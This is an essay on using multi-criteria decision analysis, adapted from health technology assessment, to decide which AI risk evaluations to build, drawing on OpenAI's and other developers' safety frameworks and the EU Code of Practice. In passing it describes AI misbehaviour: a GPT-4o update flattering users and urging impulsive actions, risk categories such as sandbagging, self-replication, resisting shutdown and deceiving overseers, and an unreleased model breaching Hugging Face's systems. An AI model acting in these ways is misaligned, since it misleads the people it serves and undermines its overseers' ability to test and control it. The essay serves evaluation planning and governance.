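# Using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis to Choose Which Emerging AI Risks to Build Evaluations For

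## Evaluations, health technology assessment and multi-criteria decision analysis

A model evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do or tends to do, which developers, governments and outside researchers use to judge risks. None of them has the staff or access to build a test for every risk a new model might pose, so they have to choose. Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the study of a drug, device or procedure to inform decisions about funding or using it. Some HTA agencies have organized those decisions with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods that compare options on several criteria, usually with scores and weights. It is an open question how far MCDA can help people decide which AI evaluations to build first.

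### A missing test

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout the next day, saw over the weekend that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

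According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update before launch with automated tests of skills such as math and coding, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model. Some of the experienced staff thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

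OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, the company's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, though that research was not yet part of the deployment process. The company had therefore foreseen the problem but had not given a test for it enough priority. A sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch, since OpenAI overrode its own testers, but the company would have had to override a measurement as well as their impressions.

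After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its review. It went further in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The preparation for this gives some idea of how much work a new evaluation takes. OpenAI first had to define unhealthy reliance and separate it from ordinary engagement. Across the whole mental health project, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. The automated test of emotional reliance uses more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. Even so, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

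### Who builds evaluations, and what limits them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any empirical assessment of an AI system's safety, capabilities or risks. One common method is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to bring out harmful behavior. Another is the benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a standardized test on a fixed set of tasks. Developers run many evaluations on their own models. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent organizations run others.

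According to Adan and colleagues, AI evaluations need computing power, access to the model, test data, software to run and score the test, and funding and agreements that keep all this available. Few organizations have all of these. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, for example, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models.

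Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and the pool overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Developers also control most of what outsiders can see and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to "black-box" use, which means that evaluators can send inputs and read outputs but cannot examine the model's internal workings. Other obstacles it lists include tight query limits and mid-test model updates that make earlier results worthless.

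Independent evaluators' access to AI companies is improving. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding them in their companies with employee-like privileges. An Illinois law of July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Better access removes one bottleneck, but the audits will draw on the same small pool of qualified people unless training expands. If a team spends months on a test of emotional reliance, it has less time to build tests for other risks.

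### Why some health agencies turned to MCDA

A health technology assessment (HTA) agency faces a budget that cannot pay for every treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use. *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Technology Assessment* (Thokala, 2011), a report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, describes how NICE's appraisals center on the extra cost of a treatment for each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) that patients gain. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. Committee members also considered factors such as disease severity, but they did so through discussion.

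Critics of this arrangement complained that cost per QALY leaves out things people value, such as innovation or relief for caregivers, and some manufacturers recommended MCDA to NICE as a remedy. Critics also objected that a committee that discusses cases without a formal process may treat the same consideration as decisive in one case and minor in the next, which makes it hard for a public body to show how it reached its decision.

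A hypothetical example in Thokala's report shows how MCDA can reverse a ranking. Drug B beats drug A on cost-effectiveness, with a net benefit of £25,600 against £15,850 when each QALY is valued at £20,000. Thokala then scores both drugs on five criteria and gives cost-effectiveness 8 of the 17 weighting points, far more than any other criterion. Drug A now wins by 12.95 to 12.73, mainly because it is more innovative. MCDA cannot settle whether innovation should make up for weaker cost-effectiveness, which is a value judgment, but it requires the committee to put a number on the trade-off that others can dispute.

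Adoption of MCDA has been uneven. The Italian region of Lombardy has used a multi-criteria framework since 2011 to decide which health technologies to introduce and which to drop. Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* that MCDA is still not a common part of such decisions in Brazil.

### The eight steps

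The standard description of multi-criteria decision analysis in health care comes from two reports by a task force of ISPOR, the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research. Both have the main title *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*. The first (Thokala, Devlin and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight steps, all of which also apply to an everyday decision such as choosing among three apartments to rent. The second (Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues, 2016) adds a checklist for carrying out the steps.

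1. *Define the decision problem.* The renter wants one apartment by the end of the month, and three are on offer at the same rent. A health agency would also settle at this point whose preferences count, and whether it needs a full ranking or only a yes or no.

2. *Select and structure the criteria.* The renter picks commuting time, floor area and hours of direct sun. Rent drops out because it is the same for all three and cannot affect the ranking.

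3. *Measure performance.* The renter times the commute, measures the rooms and notes the sun. The result is a performance matrix, a table with the raw facts about every option on every criterion. Where health analysts lack trial data, they fill the gaps with expert opinion.

4. *Score the options.* Minutes and square meters have no common unit, so the renter converts each measurement to a scale from 0 (the worst of the three apartments) to 100 (the best). Scores also carry preferences: a rise from 10 to 20 should be as welcome as a rise from 60 to 70. To check this, the renter asks which commute lies halfway in value between 45 minutes and 15. This renter answers 30, so a straight line will do. Someone who mostly dreads the very long trips might answer 40, and the line would bend.

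5. *Weight the criteria.* A weight says how much a move from the bottom to the top of one scale is worth, relative to the same move on the others. The renter cares most about cutting the commute from 45 minutes to 15 and gives that change 100 points. Going from 40 to 70 square meters gets 60 points, and going from one hour of sun to five gets 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

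6. *Calculate aggregate scores.* The renter multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Apartment | Commute (weight 0.5) | Floor area (weight 0.3) | Direct sun (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 15 min: score 100 | 40 m²: score 0 | 1 hour: score 0 | 50 |
| Park | 45 min: score 0 | 70 m²: score 100 | 4 hours: score 75 | 45 |
| Canal | 30 min: score 50 | 55 m²: score 50 | 5 hours: score 100 | 60 |

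7. *Deal with uncertainty.* Suppose the trip from the canal takes 40 minutes at rush hour. The commute score falls from 50 to about 17, the total falls to 43, and the apartment drops from first place to last. In the worked example by Thokala and colleagues, one treatment leads another by 58.25 to 55.55. A second source then puts one measurement of the trailing treatment at 6 units instead of 6.5, which lifts its total to 59.75 and reverses the order.

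8. *Report and examine the findings.* The renter looks at the result along with everything that produced it. If the canal apartment wins and the renter feels disappointed, a criterion may be missing or a weight may be wrong. Thokala and colleagues insist that the choice remains with the decision makers and is "not the tool's decision."

Analysts rarely work straight through this list. When they score the options, they often discover a fault in the criteria and have to go back. An agency that wants to reuse one model for many decisions has to set the weights before it has seen the options. Marsh and colleagues also allow a "partial MCDA," in which analysts stop after the third step if the table already shows that one option is best on every criterion or that the trade-offs are clear-cut.

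### The additive model and its alternatives

The arithmetic in the sixth step is the additive model, the most common way to combine scores in health care:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here V is the overall value of one option and n is the number of criteria. The option's scores on the criteria are v₁ to vₙ. The corresponding weights are w₁ to wₙ, and they stay the same for every option. If the weights add up to 1 and the scores run from 0 to 100, V also lies between 0 and 100. For the canal apartment, V = 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60.

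The formula lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. It gives a sound ranking only under certain conditions. The main one is preferential independence, which means that trade-offs between some criteria must not depend on how an option scores on the others.

Health analysts seldom use two other families of MCDA, outranking models and reference-level models. With outranking models, analysts compare options in pairs on each criterion, then combine the comparisons to judge whether one option is at least as good as the other overall. With reference-level models, they set a target for each criterion and look for the option that comes closest to meeting the targets.

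### Funding a treatment and choosing what to study

Health agencies decide which treatments to pay for and, separately, which treatments or questions to study. Choosing which AI evaluations to build is a decision of the second kind, because an organization must choose before it has the information the evaluations would provide. A committee voting on a drug can usually look at trial results, but a team deciding whether to test for emotional reliance may have little more than a few incidents and some expert opinion. If the team had much more evidence, it would have little need for the test.

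Health care has used MCDA mostly for investment decisions, such as whether to cover a treatment. In a literature review that Thokala and colleagues cite, 56% of the health care MCDAs supported such decisions, and only 2% supported the allocation of research funds.

There is at least one good precedent for using MCDA to help choose what to analyse. In 2009 and 2010, Thailand's National Health Security Office and two research institutes were revising the list of treatments covered by the country's universal coverage scheme. Stakeholders nominated 17 interventions, too many to study in full. The project rated all of them on five criteria: the number of people with the disease, the effectiveness of the treatment, variation in medical practice, the cost to households, and equity. After discussion, it selected nine for detailed analysis of value for money and budget impact. The funding decision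 came later, after deliberation over the findings.

There is little evidence, even in medicine, that MCDA leads to better decisions. In 2016, Marsh and colleagues knew of only one study that compared decisions made with and without it, and that study looked at choices patients make together with their doctors.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full MCDA of the kind used in HTA for choosing which AI evaluations to build. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for frameworks to determine which evaluations of AI cyber capabilities matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to prioritize AI risks using the Delphi method, a series of questionnaires meant to bring a panel toward consensus. The study covered risks rather than evaluations, and a large risk does not always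 lend itself to a useful evaluation.

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) examines when a regulator may fairly demand a particular evaluation. It weighs the information a test provides against the burden on the developer, and compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Because all three tests address the same risk, the comparison does not show whether an evaluator should work first on software vulnerabilities or on a different risk, such as emotional reliance. Even for a single risk, the paper calls weighing information against burden "an open challenge."

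## How AI developers and regulators choose what to test

The largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that name the risks they test for and the results that would make them hold back a model. Most give little explanation of how the company chose its risks, but OpenAI has published a rule for what belongs on its list. The revision that introduced this rule dropped one risk and moved others to a secondary group.

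### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls the capabilities it watches most closely Tracked Categories. It tests for them before each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

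To become a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible.* There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* At least one plausible scenario ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, the same kind of actor could not bring about the outcome at the same scale or cost. The baseline is roughly the tools of 2021.
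5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI uses each of its five criteria as a screen, a minimum requirement that good results on the others cannot make up for. This is equivalent to giving a capability 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it fails, then multiplying the five scores. A capability that meets four criteria gets 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and stays off the list. Under an additive model with equal weights, the same capability would get 80 out of 100, not far below the 100 for one that meets all five.

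The plausibility and severity criteria overlap, since both require a believable route to severe harm. This matters little when the criteria are used as screens, because repeating a requirement doesn't change which capabilities are excluded.

OpenAI's 2025 list has three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI does not rank the three, but within the first it gives priority to biological evaluations because biological threats could do more harm than chemical ones. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category. OpenAI sets this priority by comparing severity, without using the five criteria.

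### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category from low to critical. For persuasion, a medium rating meant that the model's content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A high rating meant that the model matched a "country-wide change agent" who could dramatically affect elections, and a critical rating meant that it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

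OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, but it could release only models that rated medium or below once safeguards were in place. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A rating one level higher would have blocked a release until OpenAI brought it back down. The April 2025 revision removed the persuasion category.

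The timing does not prove a motive, and OpenAI gave a different reason, writing that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead set rules for model behavior, restrict the use of its tools in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

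OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. It may fail severity, because a manipulated election can do great damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It might also fail "net new", because propagandists can hire human writers. It is unlikely to fail measurability, since OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that some outside experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others voiced concern. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas.

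Thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Alongside cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, the document covers the subject again under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. It also sets a lower bar for harm, covering risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

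For cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI estimates severity and probability and defines three tiers of capability. Harmful manipulation is back on OpenAI's list but has no tiers, so no test result would put a model over a threshold. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluations before it. This argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on fake accounts, money and an audience as well as on persuasive text, so testing the text alone may reveal little about the danger. But monitoring can detect an operation only after it has begun, and only if the people behind it use a service that OpenAI can observe.

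### The European Union's list and procedure

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice limited OpenAI's choice of the four headings. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they meet the systemic-risk rules in the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. A signatory cannot drop one of these risks, even if it fails the company's own criteria.

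The Code also has a procedure for finding other systemic risks. Signatories first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health. Signatories must consider outside research, past incidents and what they know about similar models. They then analyze each possible risk and decide whether it is systemic.

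To qualify under the EU Code, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The speed of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it also count, but they are not essential. OpenAI's criteria, by contrast, exclude any risk whose harm is neither immediate nor irremediable. A slow harm such as emotional reliance on chatbots could in principle qualify under the Code but not under OpenAI's criteria.

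In practice, the developer runs the procedure and judges the outcome. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes only the four systemic risk categories that the Code names. The procedure also produces no ranking. Whether a regulator may fairly demand a particular test is a separate question of proportionality.

### Research Categories

Some risks may be severe but hard to test for. OpenAI created a second group for them in 2025, called Research Categories, with five members:

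- *Long-range autonomy*: carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
- *Sandbagging*: performing differently in a safety test than in real use, so that the test misleads.
- *Autonomous replication and adaptation*: surviving, copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown.
- *Undermining safeguards*: deceiving overseers or sabotaging the controls on a model.
- *Nuclear and radiological*: helping someone create such a threat.

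OpenAI puts a capability here either because it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Sandbagging can weaken them because a model that hides its abilities makes every other capability test less trustworthy. For all five capabilities, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm might happen, improve the science of measurement and publish summaries where feasible. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews. OpenAI promises to test every major release for tracked capabilities, but not for these five.

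The measurability screen can remove a risk from tracking, as it did with nuclear risk, which OpenAI tracked in 2023 and later moved to its Research Categories. The company cited secrecy and physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not argue that the harm would be small, and it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and will research them first.

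The changes since 2023 are easier to follow side by side:

| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research Category | Listed, threat models still in development |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked under model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, three tiers |
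| Autonomous action and replication | Tracked under model autonomy | Research Category | Part of loss of control, exploratory tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Left out | Listed, no tiers |

The Research Categories are more relevant than the Tracked Categories to deciding which evaluations to build. OpenAI says it already has mature evaluations for the tracked areas, so new ones have to come mostly from the research areas. The framework gives little guidance on which of those to work on first, except that nuclear comes before radiological.

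In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), promised a framework that better reflects the environments in which models operate, including during training. OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December 2026.

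### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute

Anthropic, like OpenAI, left persuasion out, but for a different reason. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research, and kept cyber operations under investigation without a formal threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could pose risks but considered the capability too poorly understood to include, whereas OpenAI had based its decision on a definition of harm. Version 3, which replaced this policy in February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

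In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works out the minimum capabilities the model would need for each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four domains the raters looked for: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. But the company did not treat all risks equally. It described its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as exploratory and set no explicit rule for how much risk it would accept from them.

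The UK's AI Security Institute is in a different position because it tests other people's models and can leave some of the work to them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in February 2025, is the fullest public account of how it chooses what to test. The institute looked for risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and work that would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. OpenAI's criteria include nothing like the last of these. The institute's list at the time included chemical and biological misuse, cyber offense, autonomous systems, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as the manipulation of beliefs. When the institute was renamed, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias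 or freedom of speech.

The institute called its approach a heuristic, and the considerations can conflict. For example, a risk could have enormous potential for harm but already have five other teams working on it. The institute did not explain how it would weigh potential harm against duplicated work.

The institute did describe a pilot scheme that avoids deciding everything in advance. Automated tests that take a few days cover many areas. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of closer work by people, and the most serious cases get several weeks of expert attacks on the model and sometimes studies with human participants. The institute admitted that it did not yet know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones, which matters because nobody runs the slow test if the quick one misses a danger.

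### How companies explain their priorities

The SaferAI comparison is also the most detailed outside check on how companies set priorities. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%.

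Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four risk domains, whereas Saeri and colleagues' expert panel considered 24 risks. Most companies did not explain why they included some risks and left out others. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing criteria for inclusion, but the raters faulted both for not explaining why the excluded categories did not meet those criteria. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because, it argued, the methods for studying how likely these are to lead to real harm are still immature. This reason is similar to OpenAI's measurability screen.

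None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores that ranked detailed risk scenarios, but two had parts of such a system. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, although the raters could not find a link between this formula and any detailed account of how harm would occur.

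All twelve companies also scored only 0% to 10% on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI had made a stronger written commitment in 2023, when it promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns" and admitted that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete.

These scores call for some caution because the raters read only the published frameworks, so a company with good private practices but a thin document scores badly. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42. The overall score is a weighted average, and the weights reflect the raters' own view of what matters. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which used a broader set of indicators, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding about missing explanations is more reliable than the ranking because readers can check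 it against the frameworks.

### Which risks existing tests cover

A framework may name a risk for which few good tests exist. *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 study by Prandi and colleagues, looked for such gaps by comparing widely used public benchmarks with the EU Code's taxonomy of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. Because the benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, the researchers used a language model to judge which items in the taxonomy, if any, each question addressed, and they checked the method against human judgments.

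More than half of the relevant questions dealt with a model's tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. Almost none dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

The count somewhat exaggerates the gap. A benchmark of factual accuracy can contain thousands of short questions, while a test of self-replication may be a single task that runs for hours on a simulated computer network. Developers and government institutes also run unreleased tests, which a study of public benchmarks does not cover. Even so, *Bench-2-CoP* gives a fair picture of the existing tests available to an evaluator without privileged access. Such an evaluator would find plenty of tests for hallucination but would have to build nearly all of those for loss of control.

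### For and against screens

Screens have advantages for a company that has to defend its choices. Anyone can read OpenAI's five criteria and argue that a given risk meets or fails them. Screens are also harder to manipulate than a weighted sum, where someone who wants to keep an inconvenient risk off the list can slightly lower several scores without any single change looking unreasonable. With screens, that person has to argue that the risk fails a specific requirement. Because a tracked risk can stop a release, or even halt development, it makes sense to require every item on the list to meet a high standard.

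But this protection depends on the definitions. A company can exclude a risk by raising the threshold for severe harm, or by narrowing a category so that it no longer covers part of the risk. Screens also ignore differences in severity below the threshold, so a capability that could kill several hundred people gets the same result on severity as one that could kill nobody.

Screens also don't rank the risks that pass them. If six risks qualify and a team can build tests for only two, it must choose some other way, probably by discussion if it has no agreed method. The project in Thailand that cut 17 nominated treatments to nine needed ratings for this reason, because a list of minimum requirements might have let through all 17, or only three.

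The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also makes it harder for problems that build up slowly to qualify. Nine days after publishing its criteria, OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Sycophancy would probably have failed this requirement as well as the one for severity, since the harm accumulates in individual users and the company could withdraw the update within days. OpenAI wrote the criteria for catastrophes, so excluding sycophancy is consistent with their purpose. But a company that used them to plan all its evaluations would not have built one for sycophancy, which OpenAI turned out to lack.

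Measurability is the most awkward of the five criteria for deciding which tests to build. A risk with no good test stays off the main list, which reduces the pressure to develop one, so the risk may well still have no good test at the next review. OpenAI addresses this with its Research Categories, though they carry weaker obligations. Measurability is a reasonable condition for holding up a release, because a company should not stop a launch based on a test that does not work. But as a condition for funding a new test, it requires the test to exist already. It would be more useful to ask how likely a team is to produce a good test and how much that would cost. Both answers are matters of degree, which a pass/fail screen cannot capture.

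## Choosing the criteria

A team deciding which test to build next needs different criteria from those OpenAI uses to decide what can delay a release. In an MCDA, analysts derive the criteria by writing down what they want the decision to achieve, breaking that into parts, and cutting the list until it is short enough to score.

### From objectives to a short list

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney calls this order of work value-focused thinking. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he objects to starting with the alternatives, because they matter only as ways of getting what people value. An evaluation team that started with alternatives would probably list the tests its staff already know how to build.

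When people list their objectives for a decision, they often miss up to half of the ones they later recognize as important, even if the decision has serious consequences for them personally (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 2010). *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British government staff, recommends brainstorming what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. Some members of the group can also play the part of people the decision will affect. For AI evaluations, these might be a regulator, a developer's security staff and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening.

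Analysts then arrange the objectives in a value tree, with the overall aim at the top and narrower aims below it. They can work from the top down by asking how to achieve each aim, or from the bottom up by grouping the features that distinguish the options. According to Marsh and colleagues, the two approaches can produce different criteria. The top-down approach gives more general ones, which suit a model that an organization will use repeatedly.

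AI evaluators have another reason to start from their overall objectives when choosing criteria. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 81% of them test only known, predefined risks. A team that derived its criteria from the differences between existing tests might never think to reward tests that find unexpected failures.

A simple tree for choosing AI evaluations could look like this:

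- Reduce harm from AI by building better evaluations
  - Harm at stake
    - Severity
    - Likelihood
  - What a new evaluation would add
    - Gap in existing tests
    - Feasibility of a valid test

Only the four items at the tips of the tree need scores. Many real trees are larger. Marsh and colleagues cite a review in which health care MCDAs used 8.2 criteria on average, ranging from 3 to 19. Adding criteria makes the list more complete, but it tires the people who score and weight them, and their answers become less consistent.

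Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark* uses 46 criteria to assess the quality of 24 existing benchmarks. A checklist that long can work for existing benchmarks, but a team comparing tests that nobody has built yet could not fill in most of it.

### Ends and means

Analysts find out what people ultimately want by repeatedly asking, "Why do you care about that?" In medicine, people want to lower blood pressure because it helps prevent strokes, so preventing strokes is the end and lowering blood pressure is a means. Marsh and colleagues recommend using ends as criteria where possible, because otherwise the people setting the weights have to guess how much the means will contribute to the ends.

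Suppose a member of an evaluation team proposes measuring how well tests cover a risk by counting the existing test questions. The team can ask why that count matters, then ask the same of each answer. More questions may reveal more dangerous behavior before release. The developer could then fix the model or hold it back, and fewer people would come to harm. The count is therefore several steps removed from the goal of reducing harm.

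Counting benchmark questions can also mislead. *Bench-2-CoP* placed 88.2% of the benchmark questions under harmful manipulation, but about 94% of these dealt with hallucination or discriminatory bias. A model that hallucinates a date, for example, is not manipulating anyone. A team that relied on the count would conclude that manipulation hardly needs new tests.

Broad categories can hide gaps even when the tests in them are relevant. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists seven benchmarks that mainly test risks from an agent's memory. But none of the benchmarks it covers tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when the system condenses a long conversation to save space.

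Analysts should also avoid scoring both a means and the end it serves. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline, where preventing accidents matters because accidents kill people and damage the environment. A separate criterion for accidents would count those harms twice. For AI, a model's skill at finding software flaws and the damage from cyberattacks would form a similar pair.

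The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) says that the lower branches of a tree should be different cases of the objective above them, rather than ways of achieving it. For example, indoor and outdoor training space are both cases of training capacity, whereas hiring more trainers is a way to increase it. By this rule, feasibility does not really belong in the tree above. A team wants a feasible test only because an evaluation that does not work will not reduce harm.

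Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start instead from the decision that the test will inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that could help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the team designing the evaluation can ignore nuclear scenarios. The team then focuses on insiders and on one critical capability, moving from one computer to another inside a network. Finally, it sets a threshold, which the system meets if its code spreads and causes damage 10% of the time. A proposed evaluation that nobody can connect to a decision would fail at the first step of this process.

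### Four requirements

Marsh and colleagues set out four requirements for a set of criteria: completeness, non-redundancy, non-overlap and preferential independence. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* (Oliveira, Mataloto and Kanavos, 2019) reviewed 129 articles and found that modeling the criteria was among the five challenges reported most often. Fewer than a quarter of the studies followed good practice in discussing their models' assumptions.

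A complete set of criteria covers everything relevant to the decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency includes harm already occurring, the speed of spread and the time left to intervene. Consequences include the reach, duration and reversibility of the harm. This set is fairly complete for its purpose of deciding which risks need a response first, but it would be incomplete for choosing evaluations because neither criterion covers whether a good test exists or whether anyone could build one.

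A redundant criterion, like the rent in the apartment example, doesn't distinguish between the options. Suppose a European team is choosing among tests for the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. If the team adds "required by the Code" as a criterion, all four options get the same score, and the team wastes time weighting it. The team can drop the criterion to remove the redundancy. But the criterion would no longer be redundant if the team later added emotional reliance, which is not one of the four, so a team that plans to reuse its model might keep it. Marsh and colleagues also allow keeping a redundant criterion if dropping it would make decision makers distrust the analysis.

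Non-overlap means that no two criteria count the same thing. Trials for psoriatic arthritis often report the share of patients who improve by at least 20% and the share who improve by at least 50%. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, so an analyst who used both as criteria would count those patients twice. Using the EU Code's five broad areas of risk as scoring criteria would cause a similar problem, because some of them overlap, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes. A test for help with biological weapons could earn points under public health, safety and public security for the same deaths. Separate criteria for physical injury and loss of privacy would avoid this.

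Two criteria can be correlated without overlapping. For example, the most severe risks may also be the least tested. To check whether severity and the lack of good tests are separate criteria, a team can imagine two risks that are identical except that one already has good tests. If the team would rather work on the one without good tests, the lack of tests matters separately from severity. *Multi-criteria analysis* describes a version of this check for drug companies deciding which compounds to develop.

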